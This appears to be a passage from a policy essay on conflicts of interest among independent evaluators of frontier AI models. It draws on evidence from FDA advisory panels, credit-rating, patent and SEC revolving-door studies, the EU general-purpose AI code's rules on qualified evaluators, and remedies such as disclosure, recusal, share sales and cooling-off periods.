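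The biggest limitation is that nobody contacted the 70 candidates. Some would have refused or been too busy, and others might have been impossible to work with. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's ability to create a conflict-free panel was "speculative", and that trying would cost more and could delay decisions. FDA staff helped write that part of the study, and the FDA had already worried about losing its best experts, so the agency wasn't neutral.

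The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to its *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts*, the FDA had nearly two unconflicted experts for each open seat, and one official could have replaced the conflicted members of a panel in a week. The arithmetic is fair, since 30 people for 17 seats is about 1.8 per seat and 88 hours over four meetings is 22 hours per meeting. But it counts everyone who reported no conflict as unconflicted and assumes that all of them would have agreed to serve.

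Later experience favours the campaigners. In a letter, POGO (2011), a watchdog group in Washington, reported that waivers had never exceeded 5%, well under a legal cap of around 13%. It also reported that vacancies on the panels of the FDA's drug centre had fallen from 30% in 2009 to the mid-20s. POGO offered this as proof that recruitment was going well, but that overstates the progress, because about a quarter of the seats were still empty.

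More recent numbers are stronger. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 17 meetings about opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent roughly 490 invitations to members, about 29 per meeting, and conflict checks led to 15 recusals. The FDA let members with an apparent conflict take part seven times. It granted only one financial waiver, whereas in the 2007 study about one standing member in four had a waiver.

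These were different panels at a different time, and the figures don't show whether the newer members knew less. But the FDA found a way to hold meetings with almost no financial waivers, which Ackerley and colleagues had been unsure was possible. A shortage of experts without industry ties that seems permanent can shrink once an organisation has to search properly for them.

Recruiting independent experts is harder for AI than for medicine. Hospitals and universities employ many medical specialists who don't work for drug companies, but much of the best elicitation practice is found at AI developers. The hypothetical assessment also lasts 20 business days, while the FDA meetings in the 2007 study lasted a day or two. An h-index would be a very poor way to find elicitation engineers, who may publish little.

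A similar study would be worth doing for AI, and it needn't cost much. Researchers could take the people with industry ties who worked on recent assessments, list possible replacements for each job, and spend another few weeks phoning those candidates to ask whether they own shares and whether they would be available. This would produce better information than the FDA got from reading papers.

### Who qualifies under the EU code

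The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, includes rules for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement from the chapter's drafters that the Future of Life Institute published. Developers who sign it agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to doing their own testing.

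An evaluator is adequately qualified if it meets three conditions:

1. It has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and is technically skilled and experienced in testing models.
2. It has suitable information security protocols.
3. It has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

The first condition requires two kinds of expertise, so a virologist who has never tested a model doesn't qualify alone, but an organisation that employs both a virologist and an elicitation engineer could. For the teams that carry out tests, the code suggests qualifications such as a PhD, a published and widely used test method, or three years of relevant work. It also accepts equivalent experience in new fields, and none of these criteria requires a past job at a frontier developer.

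The second condition is a problem for the academics Reuel has in mind. A professor with two doctoral students may have all the necessary skills but no secure way to handle an unreleased model. It would usually make sense for such a group to join an established assessor's team for the length of the assessment instead of applying alone.

The code defines "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, and contract terms and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy help protect that freedom.

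That test is looser than it first appears, because it concerns only dependence on the company under assessment. Working for a rival doesn't disqualify anyone. The definition has no cooling-off period for former employees and doesn't mention shares. Someone who left the developer last month and kept a modest holding might not "depend" on it, in which case only the evaluator's own conflict policy would exclude them. If candidates in the invented calculation had to pass only this test, more than 18 would remain.

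The word "operational" could make the test much stricter. An assessor that can't do its main work without free access to a developer's models arguably depends on that developer operationally. On that reading, METR and most other organisations with relevant experience might fail the test.

### The exemption after a failed search

A developer that signs the code can go without outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it fails to appoint a qualified independent evaluator despite "early search efforts (such as through a public call open for 20 business days)" and despite promptly notifying any evaluators it identified. It must then consider the extra uncertainty from the lack of outside tests when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

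Some exemption of this kind is reasonable. Without one, a real shortage could block a release for reasons unrelated to the model, or push a developer to hire an incompetent assessor just to satisfy the rule.

But the wording does give developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The public call is only an example, and there is no minimum number of people to approach. A developer could post a notice on its website, wait four weeks and get no suitable replies. It would then avoid the expense and possible embarrassment of an outside assessment. It would still have to take the uncertainty into account, but it would decide for itself how much that uncertainty matters.

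Strict independence rules make it easier for a developer to report that no suitable assessors exist, because they let it reject more people for their ties. A developer that would rather have no assessors could push for strict rules for this reason.

The rest of the code limits the abuse somewhat. Developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, computing and time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. A call that offered five days and a slow connection to the public model would therefore not be a serious attempt to appoint anyone. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help. But developers may rely on evaluators' own assurances that they have enough staff, so the code does little to identify evaluators who accept work they can't do.

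A public call is also a poor way to find people who aren't looking for work. GAO found in 2008 that FDA officials generally considered word of mouth their most effective way to recruit panel members, although it could produce only a limited number of nominations. A good search would use both a public call and word of mouth, and would approach people directly, as Eastern Research Group could have done. It would also start months before release, since a 20-day call followed by a 20-day assessment takes eight weeks even if contracting adds no time.

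Anyone checking a claim to the exemption should ask the developer for a record of whom it contacted, when, and on what terms. The record should show how many candidates lacked the skills, how many had industry ties, how many were busy, and how many refused the conditions. If 40 people were qualified and had no industry ties but none could start within two weeks, the developer had a scheduling problem and should not get the exemption.

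## Whether industry employment biases an assessor

Nobody seems to have measured whether industry ties change what AI assessors conclude. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on government-approved private bodies that would check AI developers, calls for research on this question. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company selling a developer both training data and tests has an incentive to design tests that flatter the developer's models, but this doesn't show how often companies act on that incentive.

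Researchers have tested whether industry ties bias judgment in other fields. They have compared the votes of medical experts with and without drug company money, and reviewed the earlier work of credit analysts, patent examiners and government lawyers who later took industry jobs. Some studies found bias and others found the opposite, largely because they examined different kinds of ties to industry.

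### Two rival hypotheses

Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between watchdogs and the companies they watch. They have two opposing theories about its effects.

One theory is that industry ties soften judgement, because people do the company favours in the hope of a job, or come to see things the way its staff do. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, call the job-seeking version the "rent seeking" hypothesis. The rival "human capital" hypothesis is that ties sharpen judgement, because people who want industry jobs work harder to build and show off their expertise.

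Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, turned the human capital hypothesis into a small model of an analyst at a credit rating agency, which grades how likely borrowers are to repay. The analyst's observed accuracy is

y = αe + ε

where α is her ability, e is her effort and ε is luck. An investment bank hires every analyst whose y exceeds a certain standard. She therefore increases her effort until

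C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU

Here C′(e) is the burden on her of a little more effort, p′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of getting the job, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make her over her lifetime. She works harder at being accurate when the job is better.

This all depends on what the bank rewards. If it hires analysts for leniency, y becomes a measure of favours, and the same equation predicts that she will work harder at those. So the two hypotheses make different predictions:

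| | Ties soften judgement | Ties sharpen judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom companies hire | People who went easy on them | The most accurate people |
| Work before a move | Lenient towards the future employer | More accurate for every company |
| When more jobs open up | Leniency grows | Accuracy grows |

Both could be true of the same person, who might be scrupulous about 19 companies and generous to the twentieth.

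### People who later join the company

The clearest evidence that assessors soften their judgments comes from credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If an analyst's rating of a company rises above the others just before she joins it, an improvement in the company's finances is unlikely to be the reason, since the other agencies could see it too.

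They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before moving to them, but found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings. Market measures of credit quality indicated that the future employers' ratings became less informative, whereas they should have become more so if the analysts had rated these companies higher simply because they knew them better.

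Kempf (2019), in a summary of *The Job Rating Game*, reports a more encouraging result for a different group. Kempf matched the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's with 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009, all for securitised finance, in which banks bundle loans and sell them to investors. A separate team at Moody's made any later corrections to the ratings, so analysts could not influence the corrections Kempf used to measure their accuracy.

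Twenty-seven per cent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than about five in six of their colleagues, if accuracy follows a bell curve) were 78% more likely to get such a job, which raised their chance in any one period from the average of about 7% to roughly 12.5%.

Good analysts may be more employable, so Kempf also tested whether accuracy improved when bank jobs became easier to get. To identify those times, she used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and departures of analysts who had started in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. Both methods implied that a one standard deviation increase in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This large effect supports the human capital hypothesis.

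But Kempf also found some softening. Optimism about a particular bank's deals helped an analyst get a job at that bank, though optimism in general didn't help an analyst get hired. Only 13% of the analysts, or about 32 people, joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated, so this finding is based on few cases.

The same pattern appears among equity analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, examined analysts' reports from the year before they joined a company they covered, and found bias in their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations. An industry rule required them to disclose a job they were seeking or had accepted with such a company, but Lourie checked hundreds of these reports and found no disclosures.

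*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office were also more generous to firms that later hired them. According to Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, the data covered over a million applications and more than 10,000 examiners, around 1,000 of whom left for law firms.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions. The extra patents also had broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that they were lower in quality and that the firms weren't just submitting better applications.

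An examiner might still favour a firm because she admires its work, and join it later for the same reason. To test for this, the researchers looked at other firms close to the one that eventually hired her, as they explain in a brief for the Cato Institute. An examiner who wants to live in a particular city has a reason to please several firms there. Examiners showed much of the same leniency to these nearby firms, even though the firms never hired them. The study is still a working paper, last revised in July 2024, but it is large and its results are hard to explain unless examiners had some hope of a job.

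### Lawyers who change sides

The best-known evidence against softening comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The New York Times reported that roughly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms.

To measure how hard the lawyers had pursued their cases, the researchers used the share of losses that the SEC collected as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings and the likelihood that the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. According to IR Magazine, all three were higher when the lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of rent seeking, but concluded that the evidence as a whole fitted the human capital hypothesis.

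This makes sense because a defence firm wants lawyers who know how to win these cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that she knows how by beating the firm's clients. A credit analyst who joins a company she rated is in a different position because the company gained from the rating.

Kempf uses this difference to reconcile the studies. Those that track anyone who moves into industry tend to find that the prospect of a job improves people's work, while those limited to people who had dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favouritism. At Moody's, analysts were almost four times more likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating, so the improvement in their work probably outweighed any favouritism.

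The SEC result is weaker than the Moody's result, however. Kempf points out that nobody knows how harsh a lawyer or regulator should be, so a tough record might reflect skill or excess. The lawyers with the best prospects may also have been given the strongest cases. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) discusses how the study measured incentives. People with a stake in the matter used the result anyway. POGO noted that Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement official who had joined a major law firm, cited such a study to defend the revolving door.

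Most of these studies compare people who left with colleagues who stayed, so they can't show whether the whole office was too lenient. For example, Moody's analysts could differ in accuracy even if Moody's as a whole gave inflated ratings.

An article in ProMarket suggests that SEC enforcement lawyers may be subject to "cultural capture", in which officials absorb one side's outlook without anyone offering them anything. None of the enforcement lawyers its author identified from 2015 left to do traditional work for the plaintiffs' side, which represents investors suing companies, and only five of those he identified from 2019 had experience of suing for shareholders. Comparing SEC lawyers with one another would not detect such an influence.

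### Money from one company or from several

Researchers have studied the FDA's panels of outside experts in much more depth. These studies cover financial ties such as consulting fees and shares, not full-time jobs, but they can distinguish ties to the company under review from ties to its competitors.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of them. The researchers found 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no question about a drug, then set aside the unanimous votes and the meetings without conflicts. For the rest, they compared the votes of people at the same meeting:

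| Tie | Meetings | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

Strangely, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug. Those with ties to its maker were, if anything, less likely to support it, but that result is too imprecise to mean much. To explain the competitor result, Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with ties to any drug company may be friendlier to the whole industry. They also mention that FDA screening may have removed the worst conflicts of interest involving the makers before anyone voted.

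Removing everyone with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it wouldn't have reversed any result. The imbalance between 31 and eight is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because up to half of the votes were unanimous in the drug's favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin.

The result was very different at a 2005 meeting that the study didn't cover. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers of three painkillers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This shows that financial ties could matter when a vote is close, though one meeting doesn't establish a pattern.

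*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with no ties (odds ratio 1.16).

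The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the chance of a favourable vote at 52% for FDA advisory committee members overall, 63% for those with a financial interest only in the product's maker, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for the maker. The Milbank Quarterly's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that owning shares in, or giving paid talks for, only the maker was also associated with more support.

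The advisory board figure probably overstates how much the role changes experts' minds, because a company is likely to appoint experts who already believe in its drugs. This hardly matters to someone choosing a panel, since an expert who supported the drug before taking the company's money is just as likely to vote for it as one who came to support it afterwards.

Ties to several companies may be less of a problem because an expert who consults for five rivals doesn't depend on any one of them, and a favour to one may harm another. She may also be a more distinguished scientist, whom many companies want to hire. We can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

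In a later review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties affect their votes. But among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. That gap is partly due to selection, because companies sometimes flew in friendly speakers.

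Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more sceptical that ties matter. With the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, Cooper and Golec found a consistent but weak link to voting for approval. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Expertise explained votes better than money did. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on the panels fell sharply and votes for approval went up. The FDA has learned to run its panels with almost no financial waivers, but this suggests that it gave up some knowledge to do so. (The rise in approvals could have other causes, such as better drugs reaching the panels.)

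Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to estimate skill and bias separately. They found that members with industry ties were both more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, and that removing the ties would change votes only slightly. If that's right, excluding everyone with a tie would lose a good deal of skill to correct a small average bias. But a few members could still be very biased, and Pham-Kanter's results suggest where to look for them.

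Asking experts whether money affects them can't replace such a rule. The New York Times describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which 5% thought gifts might influence them and a third thought gifts would influence their colleagues. In another study, 85% of doctors said free trips to drug company symposia wouldn't affect their prescribing, but their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled afterwards.

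### Having worked for the company in the past

None of these studies tests whether people judge a former employer more leniently. The studies of analysts, examiners and lawyers follow people into their next job, and the FDA research mostly concerns shares and recent fees. Past employment therefore has the least evidence behind it as a source of bias, although it gets the most attention in arguments over AI assessors.

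The two hypotheses apply equally to former employees and job seekers. Old loyalties, or having to assess their own past work, may make former employees more lenient, while inside knowledge may make them more discerning.

Much of the danger probably comes from ties that often accompany past employment, such as shares in the developer or the hope of returning to a job there. These ties were associated with bias in the other fields. Someone who left the developer three years ago, sold her shares and doesn't want to return has little to gain from a favorable report, while someone who left last month, kept his shares and would like his job back has more to gain. An application form with questions only about past employers would produce almost the same answers from both.

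Judging one's own past work is the exception, because selling shares doesn't remove that bias. On the hypothetical 12-person team, the engineer who knows how models are trained has to come from a frontier developer. If she built the training system under review, someone else should examine that system, even if she no longer has any ties to the company.

### Bias against the company

Ties can also make an assessor too harsh, most obviously if the assessor left a developer in protest or works for its rival. The evidence on rivals is mixed. Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among FDA panel members with ties to competitors, and Lurie and colleagues found that such members were friendlier to the drug under review. But consulting for a competitor differs from hoping for a job there. Kempf cites an earlier version of Lourie's work, which found that equity analysts became more pessimistic about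 other companies before they moved to one they covered. An assessor who wants to join Anthropic might have a reason to be hard on OpenAI as well as easy on Anthropic.

There is no comparable evidence about people who leave in protest. An engineer might resign, saying the developer ignored his warnings about a safety filter, and then join a team testing that filter. He would know its weaknesses unusually well, but he would also look foolish if it worked, because he had publicly said it would fail.

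Someone who left a company in protest isn't necessarily wrong about it. They may have seen a real problem, and some people give up a lot of money to leave. Views formed outside a company can matter too. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that links to advocacy groups influenced FDA committee members' votes for or against approval more clearly than financial interests did.

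Wanting a reputation for rigour can also bias an assessor. If alarming discoveries impress future employers or donors, an ambitious assessor has a reason to exaggerate one. Some of the SEC lawyers' toughness may have been for show, even though their records look good under the human capital hypothesis.

An assessor who is too harsh is usually less dangerous than one who is too lenient. A falsely accused developer has the motive, staff and records to rebut the accusation, but a developer has little reason to point out a danger that an assessor missed. Still, a few false alarms would give developers a good excuse to ignore the next report or refuse assessors further access.

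### What carries over to AI

AI has far fewer employers than finance or medicine. The good effect at Moody's depended on analysts having many possible employers, most of which they weren't rating. As an invented example, suppose an assessor has recently examined three companies and every company in the industry is equally likely to offer her next job. The chance that the offer comes from a company she examined is 15% if the industry has 20 companies and 60% if it has five. So favouritism towards a particular employer, which was a side effect at Moody's, could be the main effect in AI.

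An assessor can more easily have ties to several competitors in a small industry, where working with three developers may cover most of the field. METR's embedded work at both Anthropic and OpenAI might make it less dependent on either. But both companies could object to the same kind of finding, such as one that supports strict regulation, and ties to both wouldn't protect METR from that.

The sums in AI can also be much larger. A person who owns one hundred-thousandth of a company worth $1 trillion has $10 million at stake. In the years that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so the votes provide no evidence about larger holdings. It would be rash to assume that someone with $10 million at stake is no more biased than a doctor with $20,000 of shares.

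The most serious difference is that an AI assessor's accuracy is hard to measure. Kempf could check ratings against later corrections and actual losses. But if an AI assessor reports that a model is safe and nothing bad happens, the assessor may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

This weakens the case for sharpening in particular. In Kempf's model, if the share of people hired stays the same, effort improves a person's job prospects less when luck plays a larger part in observed accuracy. If a developer can't tell a careful assessor from a lucky one, the prospect of a job gives assessors less reason to be careful. But the developer can recognise a friendly report immediately, so the incentive to please is just as strong. Some incentive to be careful remains, because developers do notice when an outsider finds a real flaw that their own staff missed, and may want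 to hire that person.

Bias would also be harder to see in an AI assessment than in an FDA vote, because assessors choose what to test and how long to keep trying. An assessor who wants to please a developer can make a model look safer than it is, without falsifying anything, by stopping elicitation a day early. Researchers couldn't detect this from published conclusions, but they might if they gave the same model to several teams and recorded how hard each team tried.

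### Which ties to restrict first

Since the evidence is borrowed from other fields, it can't support precise rules for AI, but it does suggest where to start.

A possible job at the company under assessment should be the first concern. Analysts and examiners favoured their future employers in several studies, and this kind of tie is likely to be more common in AI. Asking assessors about job talks isn't enough, because many equity analysts didn't disclose theirs. Assessors should also agree not to join the company for some time after the assessment, known as a cooling-off period. Kempf prefers narrow bans that cover only companies a person has recently rated, because a ban on all industry jobs would remove the incentive to do good work. In AI, even a narrow ban could rule out most of the major employers for someone who has assessed several of them.

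Shares in the company and paid work for it alone come next, especially a seat on an advisory board. Large shareholdings deserve a stricter rule than the FDA votes alone would justify, because those votes involved much smaller sums. Ties spread across several developers look less harmful, and disclosure is usually enough unless one tie is much larger than the rest.

Assessors should disclose grudges on the same form as jobs at a rival. An assessor who has publicly predicted that a safeguard will fail can suggest how to attack it, and somebody else can decide whether the attack worked.

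Past employment alone is the weakest reason to exclude an assessor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a blanket exclusion of people with prior connections to developers "impractical and undesirable", and nothing in the research from other fields contradicts that. A former employee who has sold her shares, has agreed not to return for a while, and does not assess her own past work is probably a safer choice than a professor who has never worked in industry but sits on the developer's advisory board.

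## Setting and applying conflict-of-interest rules

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to reveal experts' ties and determine how to handle them. For example, a team must know about the professor's seat on the advisory board before it can prefer the former employee for that reason. The usual remedies, from mildest to harshest, are disclosure, recusal, selling shares, a cooling-off period and exclusion.

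Harsher is not automatically better, because every step up the scale turns away more candidates. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is already struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Rules also work better when nobody treats a declared tie as an admission of wrongdoing, because candidates who expect a scandal have a good reason to leave things off the form. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, and researchers can often keep the financial interest and continue the work if the university manages the conflict.

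### Disclosure

An assessor can disclose ties to the lead assessor, to the readers of the report, or to both. The lead assessor can act on the information before the work starts, for example by giving the assessor a different task. Readers get it after the work is done, when they can only decide how far to trust the result.

Very few candidates will withdraw because they have to disclose their ties. Those who refuse will mostly be protecting someone else, such as a partner who works at the developer and never agreed to appear in a report. The team can usually resolve this by sharing the person's name only with the lead assessor and publishing a description of the tie.

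The easiest way to evade disclosure is to answer a narrow question truthfully. AEF-1's question about employment, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". He lists three cases in which an honest "no" leaves out something that readers would want to know:

- One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
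- A researcher consulted for OpenAI, which lists him as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A METR employee who had left OpenAI worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job.

METR comes out of the first case better than it seems to at first. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told its readers about them even though the employment question did not require it. (Whether someone in job talks with a company should be assessing it at all is another matter.)

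Better questions are easy to find in existing policies. Bak-Coleman points to the journal *PNAS*, whose authors must consider any competing interest from the 48 months before they submit a paper. The *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, covers more kinds of tie. Its grant investigators had to list family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, mentees and financial supporters wherever these might overlap with their grants. The funder counts perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

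Open Philanthropy's staff updated their lists once a year, which is far too slow for a 20-day assessment, since talks about a job can start and finish within a week. The work itself can also create ties, particularly when assessors are embedded. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR's six employees at Anthropic can publish without the company's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But they may also become friends with the people they assess, and a form completed on their first day won't show this. It would be sensible to ask assessors about their ties again halfway through and just before publication.

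A disclosure can also be too vague to use. METR's statement about "close personal relationships with AI company staff", which NPR quoted, would be equally true if a junior engineer had an old flatmate at Google or if the lead author were married to the head of safety at the company under assessment. METR's test of appearance starts from a list of conflicts and contributions, and publishing that list without names would be much more useful.

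Even a full disclosure can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer got advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

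In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers who gained from high estimates gave volunteers higher figures, and went higher still when the volunteers knew about this incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice once they knew, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to mislead once they have disclosed their interest. An assessor who has declared her shares on the first page of a report could easily feel that she has warned the reader sufficiently.

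But the advisers in the experiment could not get rid of their conflicts, whereas many assessors can. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) gave advisers that choice and found that having to disclose a conflict led them to avoid it. The volunteers also could not get advice from anyone else, whereas a lead assessor who learns that an engineer owns shares can give the test to somebody else instead of guessing how much to discount his results. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against relying on disclosure to readers alone, but a weak one against disclosure to somebody who can act on it.

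### Recusal

Recusal excludes a person from one assessment but lets them work on others. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating that organisation.

Recusing experts only from assessments of developers they have ties to excludes far fewer people than banning anyone with a tie to any developer. For example, if an assessor has 24 engineers, and a different five have ties to each of four developers, recusal leaves 19 for an assessment of any one developer. A general ban would leave four.

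Recusal is more disruptive when only one person on a team can do a job. The hypothetical team has only one engineer who knows how developers train large models, and nobody else could take over if she recused herself. A lead assessor should therefore collect conflict-of-interest disclosures before filling the posts.

Other fields restrict members with conflicts to different degrees. The American Finance Association's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2021) bars committee members from voting on family, close friends, and anyone they have written papers with in the past five years. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease, let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects, Bak-Coleman notes. AAHRPP, which accredits the programmes that protect people in medical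 research, has a stricter rule that bars ethics board members from taking part in the review of a study in which they have a conflict, except to provide information the board requests.

The AAHRPP version of recusal suits AI assessments best, because they seldom include a vote from which someone could abstain. People influence an assessment by choosing the tests, deciding when elicitation has gone far enough, and wording the conclusions. Someone who gives up a formal role but still comments on the draft has hardly recused themselves. Recusal has to cover the test plan, the runs, the analysis, the draft, and the chat channel where people discuss them.

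The exception for requested information is also worth copying. A recused former employee could answer written questions about how to read the developer's training logs, which would give the team most of her knowledge without letting her judgement influence the assessment. The lead assessor could keep her answers on file.

The word "considered" is a weak point in Apollo Research's rule, because the published version does not specify who does the considering or how large an interest must be. AFA committee members who think they might reasonably appear to have a conflict must report it to the chair and step aside. This is stricter than leaving the decision to each person's conscience, and it creates a record.

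### Selling shares

Selling shares is an attractive remedy because it removes the conflict of interest without excluding the expert, but shares in a frontier developer can be very hard to sell.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors who come from AI companies usually can't cash out their equity until after a certain period. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, and the company can often refuse a buyer or insist on buying the shares itself, so many employees have to wait until it organises a sale. Some hold options instead, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They may have to pay that price, and possibly a large tax bill, before they have shares to sell. If the company then goes public, its staff typically have to wait about another six months to sell.

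If an assessor must sell their stake in the developer before starting work, and only the developer can organise the sale, the developer can decide whether that assessor starts. It could also offer a generous price to an assessor it hopes to please.

Handing the shares to a trustee doesn't solve the problem either. A trustee can make an owner less biased by selling the original holdings and buying others without telling the owner what they are. But if the trustee can't sell the shares, the owner still knows what is in the trust. Giving the shares irrevocably to charity would work, if the company allows it and the owner is willing.

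Assessors who have to sell their shares in a company must complete the sale before they get non-public access, because they can learn things that would move the share price, and trading on them may be a crime. This is a current concern, since Bak-Coleman describes METR's assessment of Anthropic as "pre-IPO", meaning that it came before a planned sale of shares to the public.

The crudest evasion is to give the shares to a relative, as the man in Bak-Coleman's imagined case does. A subtler one is to sell the shares and bet on the company in another way. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, the policy of a publication that covers AI, closes several of these gaps by barring staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover, betting on the movements of those stocks, or owning AI-related funds, though it allows broader index funds. An assessor could adopt the same rule with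 very few changes.

In the earlier invented calculation, a ban on shares cut the number of available elicitation engineers from 30 to 18. If half of the 12 excluded engineers were able and willing to sell their shares, the number would rise to 24. But many would refuse to sell a stake that might multiply in value just to do 20 days' work. Requiring a sale is more reasonable for a permanent job at an assessor, where it can be a condition of employment. For a short assessment, a team could forbid shares for the lead assessor and anyone who judges results, but let an engineer with a small, disclosed holding do a narrow technical task.

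### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period can make people wait before assessing a developer they have left, or before joining one they have assessed. Brundage and colleagues recommend both. Evidence from finance and patents more strongly supports delaying moves into industry.

The best-known model is the one-year rule in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in auditing that company during the year before the new audit begins. Auditors can still take these jobs, but their firm then loses the client, which gives it a strong reason to monitor its staff's job negotiations.

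A rule that disqualifies the firm has another advantage for AI, because it doesn't depend on an assessor's personal promise not to join a developer for a year. Such a promise may be hard to enforce in California, where most of the leading developers are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job.

But the Sarbanes-Oxley rule covers only a handful of senior posts, and an elicitation engineer is more likely to join a developer as an engineer than as its finance chief. To prevent assessors from doing favours for future employers in AI, the rule would have to cover technical jobs at every level. That would be hard on small assessors. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can easily manage without one for a year, but an assessor that works with three developers would lose a third of its access because one employee left.

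The cost of delaying former employees depends on how fast their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that knowledge of a developer's training methods stays useful for *u* years after someone leaves, and that the cooling-off period lasts *c* years. The share of the useful time that an assessor gets is then

(u − c) ÷ u

If *u* is three years (an invented figure), a six-month ban leaves 83% of the useful time, a one-year ban 67% and a two-year ban 33%. A four-year ban would leave none, so the 48-month period that *PNAS* uses is suitable for a disclosure question but too long for a ban. Less time is lost if the ban covers only the former employer, because the engineer can assess other developers in the meantime.

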